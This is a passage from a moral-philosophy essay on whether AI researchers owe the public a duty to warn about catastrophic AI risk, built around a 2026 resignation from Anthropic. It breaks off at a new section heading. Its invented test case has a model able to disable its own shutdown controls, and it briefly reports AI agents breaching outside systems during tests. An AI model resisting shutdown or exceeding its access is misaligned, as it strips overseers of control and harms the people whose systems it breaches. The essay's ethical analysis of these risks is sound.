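# Do AI Researchers Have a Special Duty to Warn the Public?

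## What would a special duty to warn be?

A duty to warn is a moral requirement to tell people about a danger they face. Some people who build advanced AI believe it could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Whether they owe the public a warning that other people do not owe is a question of moral philosophy. Jacob Coxon's resignation from the AI company Anthropic on 8 September 2026 provides a concrete case.

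Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the first stage of making a language model, in which developers train it on an enormous body of text. By his own account he did this for three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. In seven posts on X explaining why he left, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human abilities. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Coxon said that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that staff at Anthropic understand the stakes well but race anyway because they trust no rival to build the technology as responsibly as they would. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes a further post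 about executives who "express fear privately" and choose calmer words for the press. Coxon thought the solution might include a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

According to paddo, the first of these posts had 169 million views by 13 September. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that a very similar resignation post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million.

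Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend), replied the next day in a personal capacity. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reproduces the reply. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", Hubinger wrote, and his personal estimate of the chance was above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team and also wrote in a personal capacity, said that concern inside the companies rises with seniority.

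Coxon and Hubinger both warned, but Coxon left and Hubinger stayed. Did Coxon do only what he had to, or more? Did colleagues who share the belief but said nothing in public do wrong? Silence is a matter of degree. In July 2026 staff at the leading companies (more than 1,100 by Lichtenberg's figure, over 1,300 by Nolan's) signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. But signing that letter falls some way short of telling the public that one's own work may kill them.

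### A right, a duty, or more than a duty

Suppose a colleague of Coxon's had the same beliefs and the same chances to speak, but kept quiet. If both of them had a duty to warn, she did wrong unless she has a good excuse. If his warning was supererogatory, meaning good to do but not required by any duty, she did no wrong, though we may admire him more. If he only had a right to speak, that doesn't settle whether she did wrong, since people with a right to speak may usually choose not to.

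AI company employees who have organised on the subject have argued mainly for a right to warn rather than a duty. Their best-known statement is the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, dated 4 June 2024. TIME reported that eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI staff. The other two were Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind, and Ramana Kumar, who had left it. Six people signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, so Nanda was the only current employee to sign by name. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

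The signatories begin from the risks, the gravest being a loss of control that ends in human extinction. AI companies know a great deal that outsiders do not about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how likely various harms are. They also have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, only weak obligations to pass some of this information to governments, and none to pass it to civil society. Until governments oversee them effectively, then, the public has few people besides the companies' own present and past staff who can call them to account. But sweeping secrecy agreements stop those staff from raising their concerns with anyone except the companies that may be at fault. Whistleblower law offers little help, because it concentrates on illegal conduct and many of the dangers in question break no law. The signatories therefore asked the companies to commit to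 four principles:

1. The company will neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risk, and will not punish such criticism by blocking economic benefits that have already vested, such as shares an employee has earned.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has the relevant expertise.
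3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also take concerns to the public so long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. Once an adequate anonymous channel exists, the signatories accept that people should try it first. Until then, employees should keep their freedom to go to the public.

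All four principles bind companies, and none requires an employee to say anything. A signatory could agree with every line and still hold that a colleague who never speaks does nothing wrong. The signatories claim a freedom to warn and protection from those who would punish them for using it. That protection is still at issue after OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026. The signatories come closest to asserting a duty when they describe employees as among the few who can hold the companies to account. This implies a duty only if people who are among the few able to do something important for others must do it, which the signatories do not assert. Others in the industry do speak of a duty. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the producers of AI have a duty to be honest. But the campaign for a right to warn does not depend on there being a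 duty.

Legal protection for warning the public is separate from the duty to do so. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses the letter in its treatment of whistleblowers and notes that existing protections are stronger for public employees than for private ones, although private companies build most of the large models. Weak protection makes speaking riskier, but an employee may still have a moral duty to warn when the law does not protect her. The law may also fully protect a disclosure that no duty requires.

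The idea of supererogation has a long religious history, but the modern debate began with an article by J. O. Urmson in 1958. Philosophers had sorted actions into the obligatory, the permitted and the prohibited. Urmson argued that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others fits none of these categories, because his act is far better than merely permitted, yet nobody could reproach him for holding back. Philosophers still disagree about whether such an act must involve a sacrifice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) records. Coxon's warning did involve one. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he kept his equity in OpenAI. That sacrifice alone cannot show that he went beyond duty, since a witness who testifies against a violent gang may sacrifice far more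 and still be doing only what she had to do.

Writers on whistleblowing face the same choice. A whistleblower is a member of an organisation who discloses wrongdoing or danger in it without its permission. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, observes that organisations often demote, bully or fire whistleblowers, and that some go to prison, and he asks whether such risks make whistleblowing supererogatory. Ceva and Bocchiola (2018), in *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?*, argue that whistleblowing can be praiseworthy but is not a duty when it is one individual's act of dissent, and that it is a duty when it is a practice within an organisation's own system of accountability. If they are right, the anonymous channel that the 2024 signatories asked for could protect people and, if a company built it in earnest, might also give staff a duty to use it.

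The position paper *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) quotes a scholar named Jubb, who defines whistleblowing as "a deliberate non-obligatory act of disclosure". Read as a moral claim, this definition makes a duty to blow the whistle impossible, which closes the question too early.

It is doubtful that Coxon was a whistleblower, although the headline of Mills's report calls him one. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the journalist Ian Krietzberg's objection that Coxon revealed no non-public information about either company's practices. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. Forlini complains that he offered no emails, incidents or projects that a regulator could act on, which is a fair criticism of how useful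 the posts were. But a warning need not reveal a secret. Coxon's testimony was that the people building these systems fear them and say less about it in public than in private. A duty to warn could cover such testimony as well as leaked documents.

### General, special and pro tanto duties

Anyone can have a duty to warn. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations*, a customer in a bar knows that someone has poisoned the drink of the woman beside him. He must tell her, and the basic reason is that she is a person in danger. His seat and his knowledge make him able to help. This is a general duty, one that anyone in a position to act would have.

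A promise, by contrast, is part of why someone has a duty to help, and doesn't only put them in a position to do so. Suppose a man gives up alcohol for Lent and a friend promises to remind him whenever he starts to drink. The friend owes him a reminder that a stranger at the bar does not, even if the stranger knows he has given up alcohol and could remind him just as easily. The friend has a special duty, meaning one that falls on some people because of what they have done, promised or received, or because of the position they hold. The fact that explains why a person has the duty is its ground.

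A general duty would also apply to a stranger who had the same knowledge and power to act, while a special duty would not. The encyclopedia entry acknowledges a weakness in this test. Sitting on a certain bar stool is also a position, and taking the seat was an act, so a defender of special duties has to explain which positions and acts count. The problem is acute for AI researchers because their "position" can mean either the job they hold, with whatever responsibilities come with it, or merely what they get to see at work.

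The distinction matters because a special duty may demand more. A holidaymaker who sees a swimmer in trouble has to shout for help or throw a rope. A lifeguard has to swim out, even in waves so rough that a holidaymaker who did the same would be a hero, and the presence of other strong swimmers on the beach doesn't excuse him. So the same act can be a duty for one person and more than duty requires of another. If AI researchers are like the lifeguard, Coxon may have done only what he had to. If they are like the holidaymaker, whether he did more than his duty depends largely on how much he risked.

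Duties of both kinds can be pro tanto, meaning that they have real weight but other considerations can outweigh them. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch should break the promise in order to drive an injured cyclist to hospital. The promise still counted, so she owes her friend an explanation. A researcher might likewise have a pro tanto duty to warn the public and a pro tanto duty to keep her employer's secrets. A good ground for the duty to warn shows that she needs a justification for staying silent, but not whether she has one.

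### Four tests for a ground

Six considerations might give researchers a duty to warn. Anyone who can prevent serious harm to others with little sacrifice ought to do so, which philosophers call the duty of easy rescue. Researchers know things that outsiders do not. They help build the dangerous systems and profit from them, and they may hold a professional role that carries its own duties. The public may also have a claim to know about risks that others impose on it. Each consideration has to pass the same four tests.

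*Does it apply specifically to AI researchers?* A reason to warn the public that applies to every adult who reads the news does not create a special duty. If it applies equally to researchers, investors and the builders of data centres, it may create a special duty, but not one specific to researchers. The reason may also apply to only some researchers, since the label covers both a person who tests the most capable models for dangerous abilities and a person who improves a translation app.

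*Does it require a warning?* People who think they are involved in something dangerous can respond in several ways. Coxon warned and resigned, and Hubinger warned and carried on. Another researcher might resign silently, or stay and give her salary away. A factory owner who is poisoning a river first owes it to the villages downstream to stop, and owes them a warning until she does. Several of the six considerations make it plausible that researchers owe somebody something, but it takes more argument to show that they owe a warning. Even Coxon's appeal to other researchers to "take this moment to call for different conditions" was closer to a call for protest than a call for warnings.

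*Do researchers owe the duty to the public?* A person who is owed a duty has a complaint of her own if it is breached, and she can often waive the duty beforehand. Many duties of disclosure are owed to a narrow group. Nolan notes that before a company sells shares on an American exchange, it must publish a prospectus disclosing its risks, and for OpenAI and Anthropic these might include existential ones. A prospectus is meant to inform investors. People who will never own a share have just as much to lose from a catastrophe, but a duty to investors gives them no complaint if nobody tells them about the risk.

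*How much personal sacrifice can it require?* The consequences of speaking up can range from an awkward afternoon to the loss of a career. Coxon gave up a job and some shares he had not yet earned. Six of the thirteen signatories in 2024 were unwilling to give their names. If the duty lapses whenever a warning would require much sacrifice, nearly every silent researcher has met it. The answer may well depend on what grounds the duty, as it does for the lifeguard and the holidaymaker.

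### Six people and one test result

Real researchers usually fit several of these descriptions at once, so an invented case helps to separate them. An AI company tests an unreleased model and finds that, under conditions ordinary customers could create, the model can disable its own shutdown controls. The company plans to release the model without disclosing this grave hazard.

A contractor whom the landlord pays to repair the building's screens happens to see the result and understands it. A university researcher published a method years ago that the company used in the model, but she earns nothing from it and has not heard of the test. A shareholder has not heard of the test either, and he bought his shares from another investor, so none of his money reached the company. The evaluator who ran the test works for the company, which pays her in salary and shares to look for such hazards. A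 pretraining researcher on similar pay helped train the model and learned of the result from a colleague. The chief executive read the evaluator's report and approved the release.

| | Knows of the hazard | Contributed to the model | Profits from it | Has a role that may carry a duty | Imposes the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | yes | no | no | no | no |
| University researcher | no | yes | no | no | no |
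| Shareholder | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Evaluator | yes | arguable | yes | yes | arguable |
| Pretraining researcher | yes | yes | yes | arguable | arguable |
| Chief executive | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The duty of easy rescue has no column because it reaches anyone who knows of the hazard and can speak at small cost.

The case is simpler than real life because nobody in it disputes the hazard. Coxon and Hubinger hold a belief about where a whole technology is heading, and many serious researchers, as The Next Web points out, put the chance of extinction far lower than Hubinger does, some at effectively zero. Still, the belief is not fringe. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance to extinction or a similarly severe outcome. We can therefore assume that a researcher who believes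 in the danger does so reasonably, though her belief may be false and she need not be certain of it. A man who smells smoke in a theatre can have a duty to tell the usher even if the smoke turns out to be a stage effect. The question here is what the researcher owes the public, given what she believes, and not how sure she must be before she speaks, whom she should tell first or which details she should keep back.

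The university researcher and the shareholder cannot warn anyone about a result they have not heard of. Suppose they both learn of it, so that they know what the contractor knows. If the university researcher then owes a warning that the contractor does not, or must sacrifice more to give it, the reason must be her contribution. If the shareholder does, the reason must be the profit. The contractor did not build the model, promise anything or earn anything from it, so whatever he owes, anyone else who had seen that screen would owe too.

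## Is the ordinary duty of easy rescue enough?

The contractor who happens to see the test result is in much the same position as a man who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning. The man did not push the child in, is not paid to watch the pond, and has promised nothing to anyone. He must still wade in, because the child will otherwise die and he would only ruin his clothes. If this duty to rescue also requires anyone who reasonably fears an AI catastrophe to warn the public, there may be no need to look for a special duty. Whether it requires a warning depends on how much a rescuer has to sacrifice and how closely a warning resembles a rescue.

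### How much a rescuer has to sacrifice

Peter Singer (1972) used the pond example in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* to argue that people in rich countries ought to give far more to famine relief. He stated a strong and a weak principle, either of which would explain why the man must wade in. The strong principle is that we ought to prevent something bad whenever we can do so "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance". The weak principle is that we ought to prevent something very bad whenever we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant.

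Both principles require a rescue that would only muddy the rescuer's clothes, but they differ when it would end a researcher's career. The strong principle requires her to give up her career if that would prevent the catastrophe, because one career is not comparable in importance to the survival of humanity. The weak principle excuses her, however many people die, because a career is still morally significant. Singer believed the strong principle and offered the weak one because he thought it undeniable. In a later postscript, he conceded that the weak principle lets people avoid the duty too easily.

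T. M. Scanlon's Rescue Principle, from his book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), falls between the two. It holds that a person does wrong if she could prevent something very bad by making "only a slight (or even moderate) sacrifice" and doesn't (quoted in Giubilini, Douglas and colleagues, *Quarantine, isolation and the duty of easy rescue in public health*, 2017). Scanlon also counts what she has given up in earlier rescues, so a long series of moderate sacrifices cannot add up to an unlimited one.

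Giubilini and colleagues propose their own limit. A rescuer must act if the benefit to others is large relative to her sacrifice and the sacrifice is "reasonably bearable", and what is bearable does not depend on how many people she would save. They apply this to the 2014–2015 Ebola outbreak, when quarantined families lost their livelihoods and sometimes went without food or water. In their view, those families had no duty of easy rescue to submit to quarantine, even though it might have stopped an epidemic. They might have had that duty if the state had fed and compensated them.

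Philosophers disagree about where the limit lies. *Duties to rescue* (Douglas, 2016) introduces the dispute in medical ethics, which centers on *Rescuing the duty to rescue*, an article by the bioethicists Rulli and Millum (2014). They found that their colleagues constantly appeal to the duty without having settled how large a personal sacrifice must be to outweigh it or how many cases it covers.

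Rulli and Millum doubt that the duty requires only trivial sacrifices. Suppose a man can save a child caught on a railway line only by pushing his expensive sports car into the path of the train. Many people think he must. Their other example is a duty to warn. A psychiatrist has to warn a person whom a patient threatens, although a doctor who breaks confidentiality may face civil or criminal liability. This example does not show that a bystander would have to run the same legal risk, because a psychiatrist has taken on a professional role, and Rulli and Millum hold that such roles make duties of rescue more demanding.

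The sports car case is better evidence, though not everyone would generalise from it. *How Much for the Child?* (2012) defends the view that ordinarily we need bear only a moderate cost, even to save a child who is dying in front of us, and treats the cases that seem to demand more as special ones involving undue risk or shared costs. The pond case also can't support a principle as demanding as the one Singer prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* notes that he would need a case in which a person was clearly obliged to give up something like both legs to save the child, and people do not agree that anyone is obliged to do that.

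The problem of scope arises because there are so many easy rescues. A medical researcher in sub-Saharan Africa who can easily give antimalarial drugs to a sick volunteer could just as easily treat the volunteer's neighbours, and someone on another continent could pay for the drugs. Similarly, an AI researcher who posts a warning today could post another tomorrow with ten minutes' work, and so on for years. Scanlon's allowance for past efforts reduces this problem, and so does the fact that people gain less from hearing a warning again.

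### When the rescue is a warning

Sometimes a rescue requires only a warning. *Addressing Incidental Findings in Neuroimaging Studies* repeats Jeremy Bentham's example of a man walking with a lighted candle into a room where gunpowder lies scattered. A bystander who knows about the gunpowder can save him just by shouting.

The man with the candle can avoid the danger by stopping where he is, but a member of the public who learns that AI may kill her cannot avoid it on her own. She can vote, protest or write to a politician, but whether any of that protects her depends on what millions of other people do. This partly supports Forlini's complaint that Coxon did not tell the public what to do, and that such posts leave people "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". *When Does ‘Can’ imply ‘Ought’?* argues that the burdens of helping include burdens on the people helped, and fear that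 leads to nothing is one of these. It is small compared with the danger, so it rarely justifies silence, but a warning does more good if it includes something people can act on.

Such a warning may also not count as a rescue. The Stanford entry describes a person who is on her way to make an urgent donation that will save two lives when she passes a drowning child. Many people think she must stop for the child, although one more person will die if she does. If they are right, the duty of emergency rescue is separate from the general duty to do good, and stronger. A warning about where AI is heading resembles the donation in some ways, since most of the people in danger are far away and many others could give the warning. The contractor's case is closer to that of the drowning child, because one company is about to release a dangerous model and few people outside it know. So the duty of rescue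 applies more clearly to an insider who knows of a specific hazard than to one who, like Coxon, has a general fear.

### De George's five conditions

Writers on whistleblowing ask for more before they call a disclosure a duty. The business ethicist Richard De George proposed a rule of thumb for engineers and other employees of large companies, which Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces. An employee may go public about a product's safety if she meets the first three of these conditions, and must go public if she meets all five:

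1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
2. She has told her superiors of her concerns.
3. If they did not satisfy her, she has tried every channel inside the company, up to the board of directors.
4. She has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right and company policy is wrong.
5. She has strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

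The evaluator in the invented case could meet the first four conditions because the hazard is grave, she can take it to the board, and her own test report documents it. She might also meet the fifth if a regulator had the power to stop the release.

An insider with Coxon's more general fear is much further from being obliged to warn the public. Extinction is serious enough to meet the first condition, if a chance of harm counts. She can easily tell her superiors, some of whom already agree with her. She can also go to the board, though no single board can remove a danger that comes from several companies racing one another. She fails the fourth condition because reasonable and impartial observers disagree about the risk of extinction, and Coxon himself had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. She also fails the fifth, since she can't show that her warning would prevent the catastrophe. TU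 Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* sets weaker conditions. It requires only good reason to believe that disclosure will probably prevent the harm without an unreasonable burden, and as many internal steps as the danger makes reasonable. She would still fail, because she is far from being able to promise that her warning would probably prevent extinction.

De George's fifth condition demands strong evidence of success, which is too strict a limit for every duty to warn. If a swimmer is drowning and a rope is lying on the beach, a bystander must throw it even if it has only one chance in ten of reaching him. The condition makes better sense as protection for employees who stand to lose a great deal, since it would be harsh to make them ruin themselves for a disclosure that will probably achieve nothing. When speaking carries little risk, a much smaller chance of success should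 be enough. (Michael Davis, who bases the duty on complicity instead, objects that real whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm.) De George was also concerned with information about a product's safety, so a researcher who says only that she fears what she is building may not need to meet his conditions at all.

In *Risky rescues and the duty to blow the whistle*, Vandekerckhove and Tsahuridu (2010) accept that a positive moral duty to prevent harm by whistleblowing may be defensible, but they argue that legislating it is not feasible. They distinguish the rights and duties of justice that whistleblowing involves from those of benevolence. Legislation began with matters of justice, and they see a tendency to extend it to benevolence, on the model of the Good Samaritan who helps a stranger. They argue that a state cannot do what enforcing a duty to blow the whistle would require: specify who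 should know what, minimize the risk to the whistleblower, and deal adequately with people who raise mistaken concerns.

A law that punished silence would be hard to enforce at AI companies, because a prosecutor would have to show which of several hundred employees ought to have understood a test result. It would also push people to report every worry, in a field where informed people disagree about how serious the worries are. These problems don't excuse the contractor who keeps quiet about what he saw, since the law leaves many wrongs unpunished because courts would handle them badly.

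### One in a billion

Suppose a researcher's warning would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people by one in a billion. The expected value of an outcome is its value multiplied by its probability, so in expectation the warning saves

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 8 lives.

The warning will almost certainly change nothing, but there is a tiny chance that it will save everyone, so the figure of eight is not a forecast of how many people it will save.

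On an expected-value view, the researcher ought to do whatever has the highest expected value, counting her own losses no more than anyone else's. Saving eight lives in expectation matters more than her career, so she must warn the public. She would have to warn them even if she would die as a result. The expected number of lives saved would fall to one, equal to her own, only if her warning reduced the risk of everyone dying by just one in eight billion.

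A view that caps the sacrifice gives a different answer. Eight lives are a large benefit relative to a career, but Giubilini and colleagues also require the loss to be bearable. If losing her career is more than she can reasonably bear, she has no duty to warn, even if warning would save eight million lives in expectation instead of eight. The two views differ only when warning requires a large sacrifice. *Why genomics researchers are sometimes morally required to hunt for secondary findings* defines an easy rescue as one with a small expected burden on the rescuer and a large expected benefit to the person rescued. By that definition, spending an evening on a letter that saves eight lives in expectation is an easy rescue, and both views require it.

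Scanlon's wider theory gives another reason not to add up the risks to everyone. He asks what objection each individual could raise to a principle, and he does not combine the objections. Before any catastrophe, each member of the public can object only that silence raises her own chance of death by one in a billion. That is less than the risk of a short car journey, so her objection is weak when set against someone's livelihood. If the catastrophe came and the warning would have prevented it, each person killed would have as strong an objection as anyone could have. Philosophers who share Scanlon's approach disagree about which of these objections should count.

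Another objection applies to any argument that multiplies tiny probabilities by huge stakes. In an example known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic tomorrow to save a vast number of lives. You think he is almost certainly lying. But however small a chance you give him of telling the truth, he can name a number of lives so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Many philosophers conclude that we shouldn't decide what to do by expected value alone. A cap on how much you must sacrifice only partly solves the problem, because losing a wallet is bearable and could still be required.

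Unlike the victim of the mugging, the researcher does not think the danger itself is far-fetched, and Hubinger puts it above 10%. Her own influence over it is tiny, much as one vote has a tiny influence over a national election. But we cannot safely ignore all influences below some threshold. If a thousand researchers could each lower the risk by one in a billion, together they would lower it by one in a million, which saves 8,000 lives in expectation. They would lose all of that benefit if each dismissed her own part as too small to count.

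A more practical difficulty is that the figure of one in a billion is invented. Nobody can measure effects this small or be sure whether they raise or lower the risk. If a warning led a rival government to believe that superintelligence was near and to speed up its own programme, it might raise the risk by one in a billion and cause eight deaths in expectation. A researcher who has good reason to think that warnings help on balance can set this worry aside. Without such a reason, multiplying by eight billion gives a result no more reliable than the original guess.

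### When a warning costs a career

One objection is that the duty of easy rescue cannot require researchers to give a warning that would end their career, because doing so is not easy. Bouville (2008), in *Whistle-Blowing and Morality*, argues that retaliation against whistleblowers is so severe that morality must permit them to stay silent. Anyone who accepts a limit on how much morality can require people to sacrifice will agree that the duty to warn also has a limit.

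But the burden of warning depends on how a person warns. Delmas (2014), in *The Civic Duty to Report Crime and Corruption*, defends a duty to tell the public about serious government wrongdoing when the authorities are unreliable, but allows that the personal burden can override it. She adds that anonymity can reduce this burden. Deep Throat, the *Washington Post*'s source on Watergate, kept his identity hidden for decades. People can also warn together. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among those who signed the July letter on pacing AI development. A company can hardly fire everyone who signs a letter like that. If a researcher can warn in one of these ways without much burden, the heavier burden of another way doesn't excuse her from warning.

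A law or company policy that made warning safe could therefore give a silent researcher a duty to warn, just as food and compensation could give a family a duty to submit to quarantine. Such protection can also help people who would have spoken anyway.

However, the warnings that require the least sacrifice may also be the least convincing. Readers cannot easily check that an anonymous author works where she says she does, or that she isn't promoting her employer's product by exaggerating its power. Coxon answered that suspicion by telling Mills that he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Giving up his shares helped make him credible. A duty of easy rescue, at least one that limits personal sacrifice, can require the anonymous letter but not the resignation, even if the resignation would do much more good.

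### When one more warning may change nothing

Coxon's warning followed several from better-known people. Lichtenberg counts it as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated departure or mass statement from a leading AI company since 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the risks. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 and wrote that "the world is in peril". He reached about a million people in two days, a small fraction of Coxon's audience. A researcher who looked at this record in August 2026 could reasonably have concluded that another resignation would achieve little.

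She would have underestimated the response. Lichtenberg reports that within about 48 hours of Coxon's posts, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that later that month Amodei called on the industry to slow down and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. They add that on 29 September leading AI executives signed an accord on the safety of frontier models with President Trump, who had earlier dismissed such warnings as a hoax.

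This doesn't show that Coxon caused these events. In the same month, AI companies disclosed that their agents had breached outside systems, including government websites, during tests, and Lichtenberg thinks growing public hostility to data centres had already made the audience receptive. Binding law also came more slowly than promises. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as running into political intransigence in Washington, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills on frontier AI by 4 December. All three would let the government block dangerous models, but none was yet law.

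The record does undermine the confident prediction that one more warning will change nothing. Lichtenberg draws on research into cascades, in which people adopt a belief because they see that others hold it. Chance details, such as timing or who shares a post first, can start a cascade. If warnings spread this way, nobody can tell in advance which one will work. The research is also a reason for caution, because a cascade can spread a false alarm as readily as a true one.

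The futility objection also depends on judging each warning separately, but warnings can support one another. Coxon's claim about what insiders believe became much harder to dismiss once Hubinger and Marks had confirmed it and Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, had called his account "broadly accurate". A colleague who adds her name may make the first warning more credible even if she reaches few new people. This works best when she reports something she has observed, because only repeating what everyone else is saying adds no evidence.

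Delmas answers the futility objection differently. She holds that informing the public about government wrongdoing is worthwhile even if it will continue, because citizens have a claim to govern themselves. That may be true of AI companies as well, but it is no longer an argument from rescue, since a warning that cannot prevent harm may respect people but does not rescue them.

### When hundreds of colleagues could warn instead

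Singer argues that a person's duty to rescue a child drowning in a pond is no weaker when other people have also noticed the child and are doing nothing. By the same reasoning, a researcher isn't excused from speaking because hundreds of others know the same things.

Singer also rejects the argument that a donor need give only £5 because £5 from everyone in his position would be enough for the refugees, and he has no reason to give more than the others. This would follow if everyone else did give £5, but they don't, so a donor who stops at £5 leaves people starving whom he could save. Singer accepts, though, that what others have already given matters, because later donors know how much more the refugees need. The same holds for warnings. A researcher still has a duty to warn if her colleagues could warn but haven't. If they have, they may already have done most of what she could do, unless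 she can add evidence of her own.

Liam Murphy defends something closer to the £5 argument. He holds that each person must do only what her share would be if everyone did theirs, since a duty should not grow because other people neglect it. The Stanford entry sets out an objection. Suppose two people could save a third person for $20, and one of them refuses to pay his $10 share. On Murphy's view, the other has no duty to pay the full $20, which seems far too lenient when a life is at stake.

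Another way to narrow the duty is to give it only to the person best placed to help. The rule of rescue in *Is there a civic duty to support medical AI development* binds someone only if nobody else is more capable of helping. That works for a car crash with a surgeon on the scene. At an AI company, it would assign the warning to the chief executive or a famous scientist, and everyone else could stay silent even if that person did not speak. The collective duty of easy rescue in *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society* fits better. It covers cases where many people can together produce a large benefit with little burden on each. A group of researchers who could safely issue a joint warning would have such a duty, and each would have to do her part once enough of the others were willing.

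### A duty that anyone would have

The duty of easy rescue survives these objections, but it is not very specific to AI researchers. It applies to them because they know about the danger and people are likely to believe them. It applies in the same way to the contractor once he has seen the screen, and to a journalist who receives a leaked copy of the result. Someone who has only read Hubinger's posts could pass them on to a neighbour, though by now that would add little.

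The duty of easy rescue requires a warning only when warning is a good way to prevent the harm. If a researcher could fix a fault in the model that afternoon, the duty would require her to fix it. Hubinger could argue that his alignment work saves more lives in expectation than his posts do. He could do both, so that argument would not excuse silence, but it might excuse him from giving a warning that would get him dismissed.

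Researchers would owe this duty to the people in danger, which means the public, including people in countries with no AI industry. The drowning child's complaint against the man who walks past does not depend on any contract or shareholding. On Scanlon's approach, though, each person's complaint may be weak if the warning had only a tiny chance of helping her.

The duty of easy rescue can require either a moderate or an enormous sacrifice, depending on which principle is right. If the required sacrifice is capped, a researcher who could have warned the public safely but did not has done wrong, while one who would have lost her livelihood may not have. On Singer's strong principle, both may have done wrong, but so may a contractor who kept quiet to protect his livelihood. Neither principle requires more of the researcher who trained the model than of a contractor who repaired the screens.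 If she has to risk her job to warn the public and he does not, her extra duty must come from something other than easy rescue.

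## Does knowing about unreleased systems create a duty?

The contractor saw one test result by accident. Staff at a frontier AI company see such results in the course of an ordinary week, some of them for models that nobody outside can try. The 2024 letter on a right to warn began from this difference, which suggests an argument that insiders owe the public more than a passer-by does:

1. Many people face a grave danger.
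2. Insiders know about it.
3. The people in danger do not know, and cannot find out for themselves.
4. Only the insiders can tell them.
5. If they knew, they could do something to reduce the danger.
6. So the insiders have a duty to tell them, and other people do not.

If only insiders know about a dangerous unreleased system, it is hard to deny that they must warn the public, since nobody else can. But their duty may still be a general one. If only one man is near a drowning child, he is the only one who has to save the child, but he has to because of a duty that everyone shares. The argument therefore leaves open whether insiders' knowledge creates their duty or only enables them to carry out a duty that everyone has. The argument also depends on how AI companies work in 2026, because the public can find out about some dangers without an insider's help.

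### Is knowledge a ground?

The contractor and the evaluator know the same thing about the model. If knowledge created a special duty, he would have that duty as much as she does, and he might have to give up more than he would for an ordinary rescue. Suppose that going public would lose him most of his income, and that a passer-by would not have to give up that much to save a stranger. It would be odd to tell the contractor that he must make this sacrifice because he happened to look up from his work at that moment. He has only the general duty, like the customer in the bar.

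Knowing something that hardly anyone else knows does affect a person's duty to warn. If she is one of two people able to give a warning, she can't assume that somebody else will, and her words are more likely to change something than another post on a familiar theme. But that is just as true of the contractor. Rare knowledge takes away some of the excuses a person might have had under the general duty, but it doesn't raise the limit on how much she must give up.

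Expertise works the same way. When a passenger collapses on a train, a doctor has to do more than the other passengers because she can do more with the same effort. If she must also risk a dangerous infection, it is because of her profession, as it was for the lifeguard. A well-read passenger who knew as much as she does would not have to run that risk.

Another reason to doubt that the duty comes from knowledge is that a researcher could then escape it by not looking. She could, for example, skip the meeting at which the evaluators present their results. This seems right for the contractor, who does no wrong by attending only to his own work, but it is absurd for the evaluator, whose job is to find out. A chief executive who tells her staff not to send her bad results also does wrong. In this version of the case, none of the three knows about the hazard, so knowledge can't explain why only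 the evaluator and the executive do wrong. The explanation must be their jobs or their part in creating the hazard.

An insider who helps hide a danger may have a stronger duty to warn the public than one who only knows about it. Suppose a walker notices that a footbridge is rotten. The owner of a nearby café also knows, and he painted over the rot last week so that hikers would keep coming. He has a stronger duty than the walker to warn the next hiker, because he is the reason she can't see the danger. An employee who cuts a grave finding from a published safety report may be in a similar position, and her extra duty would come from having hidden the danger.

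### Atomic scientists, therapists and climate scientists

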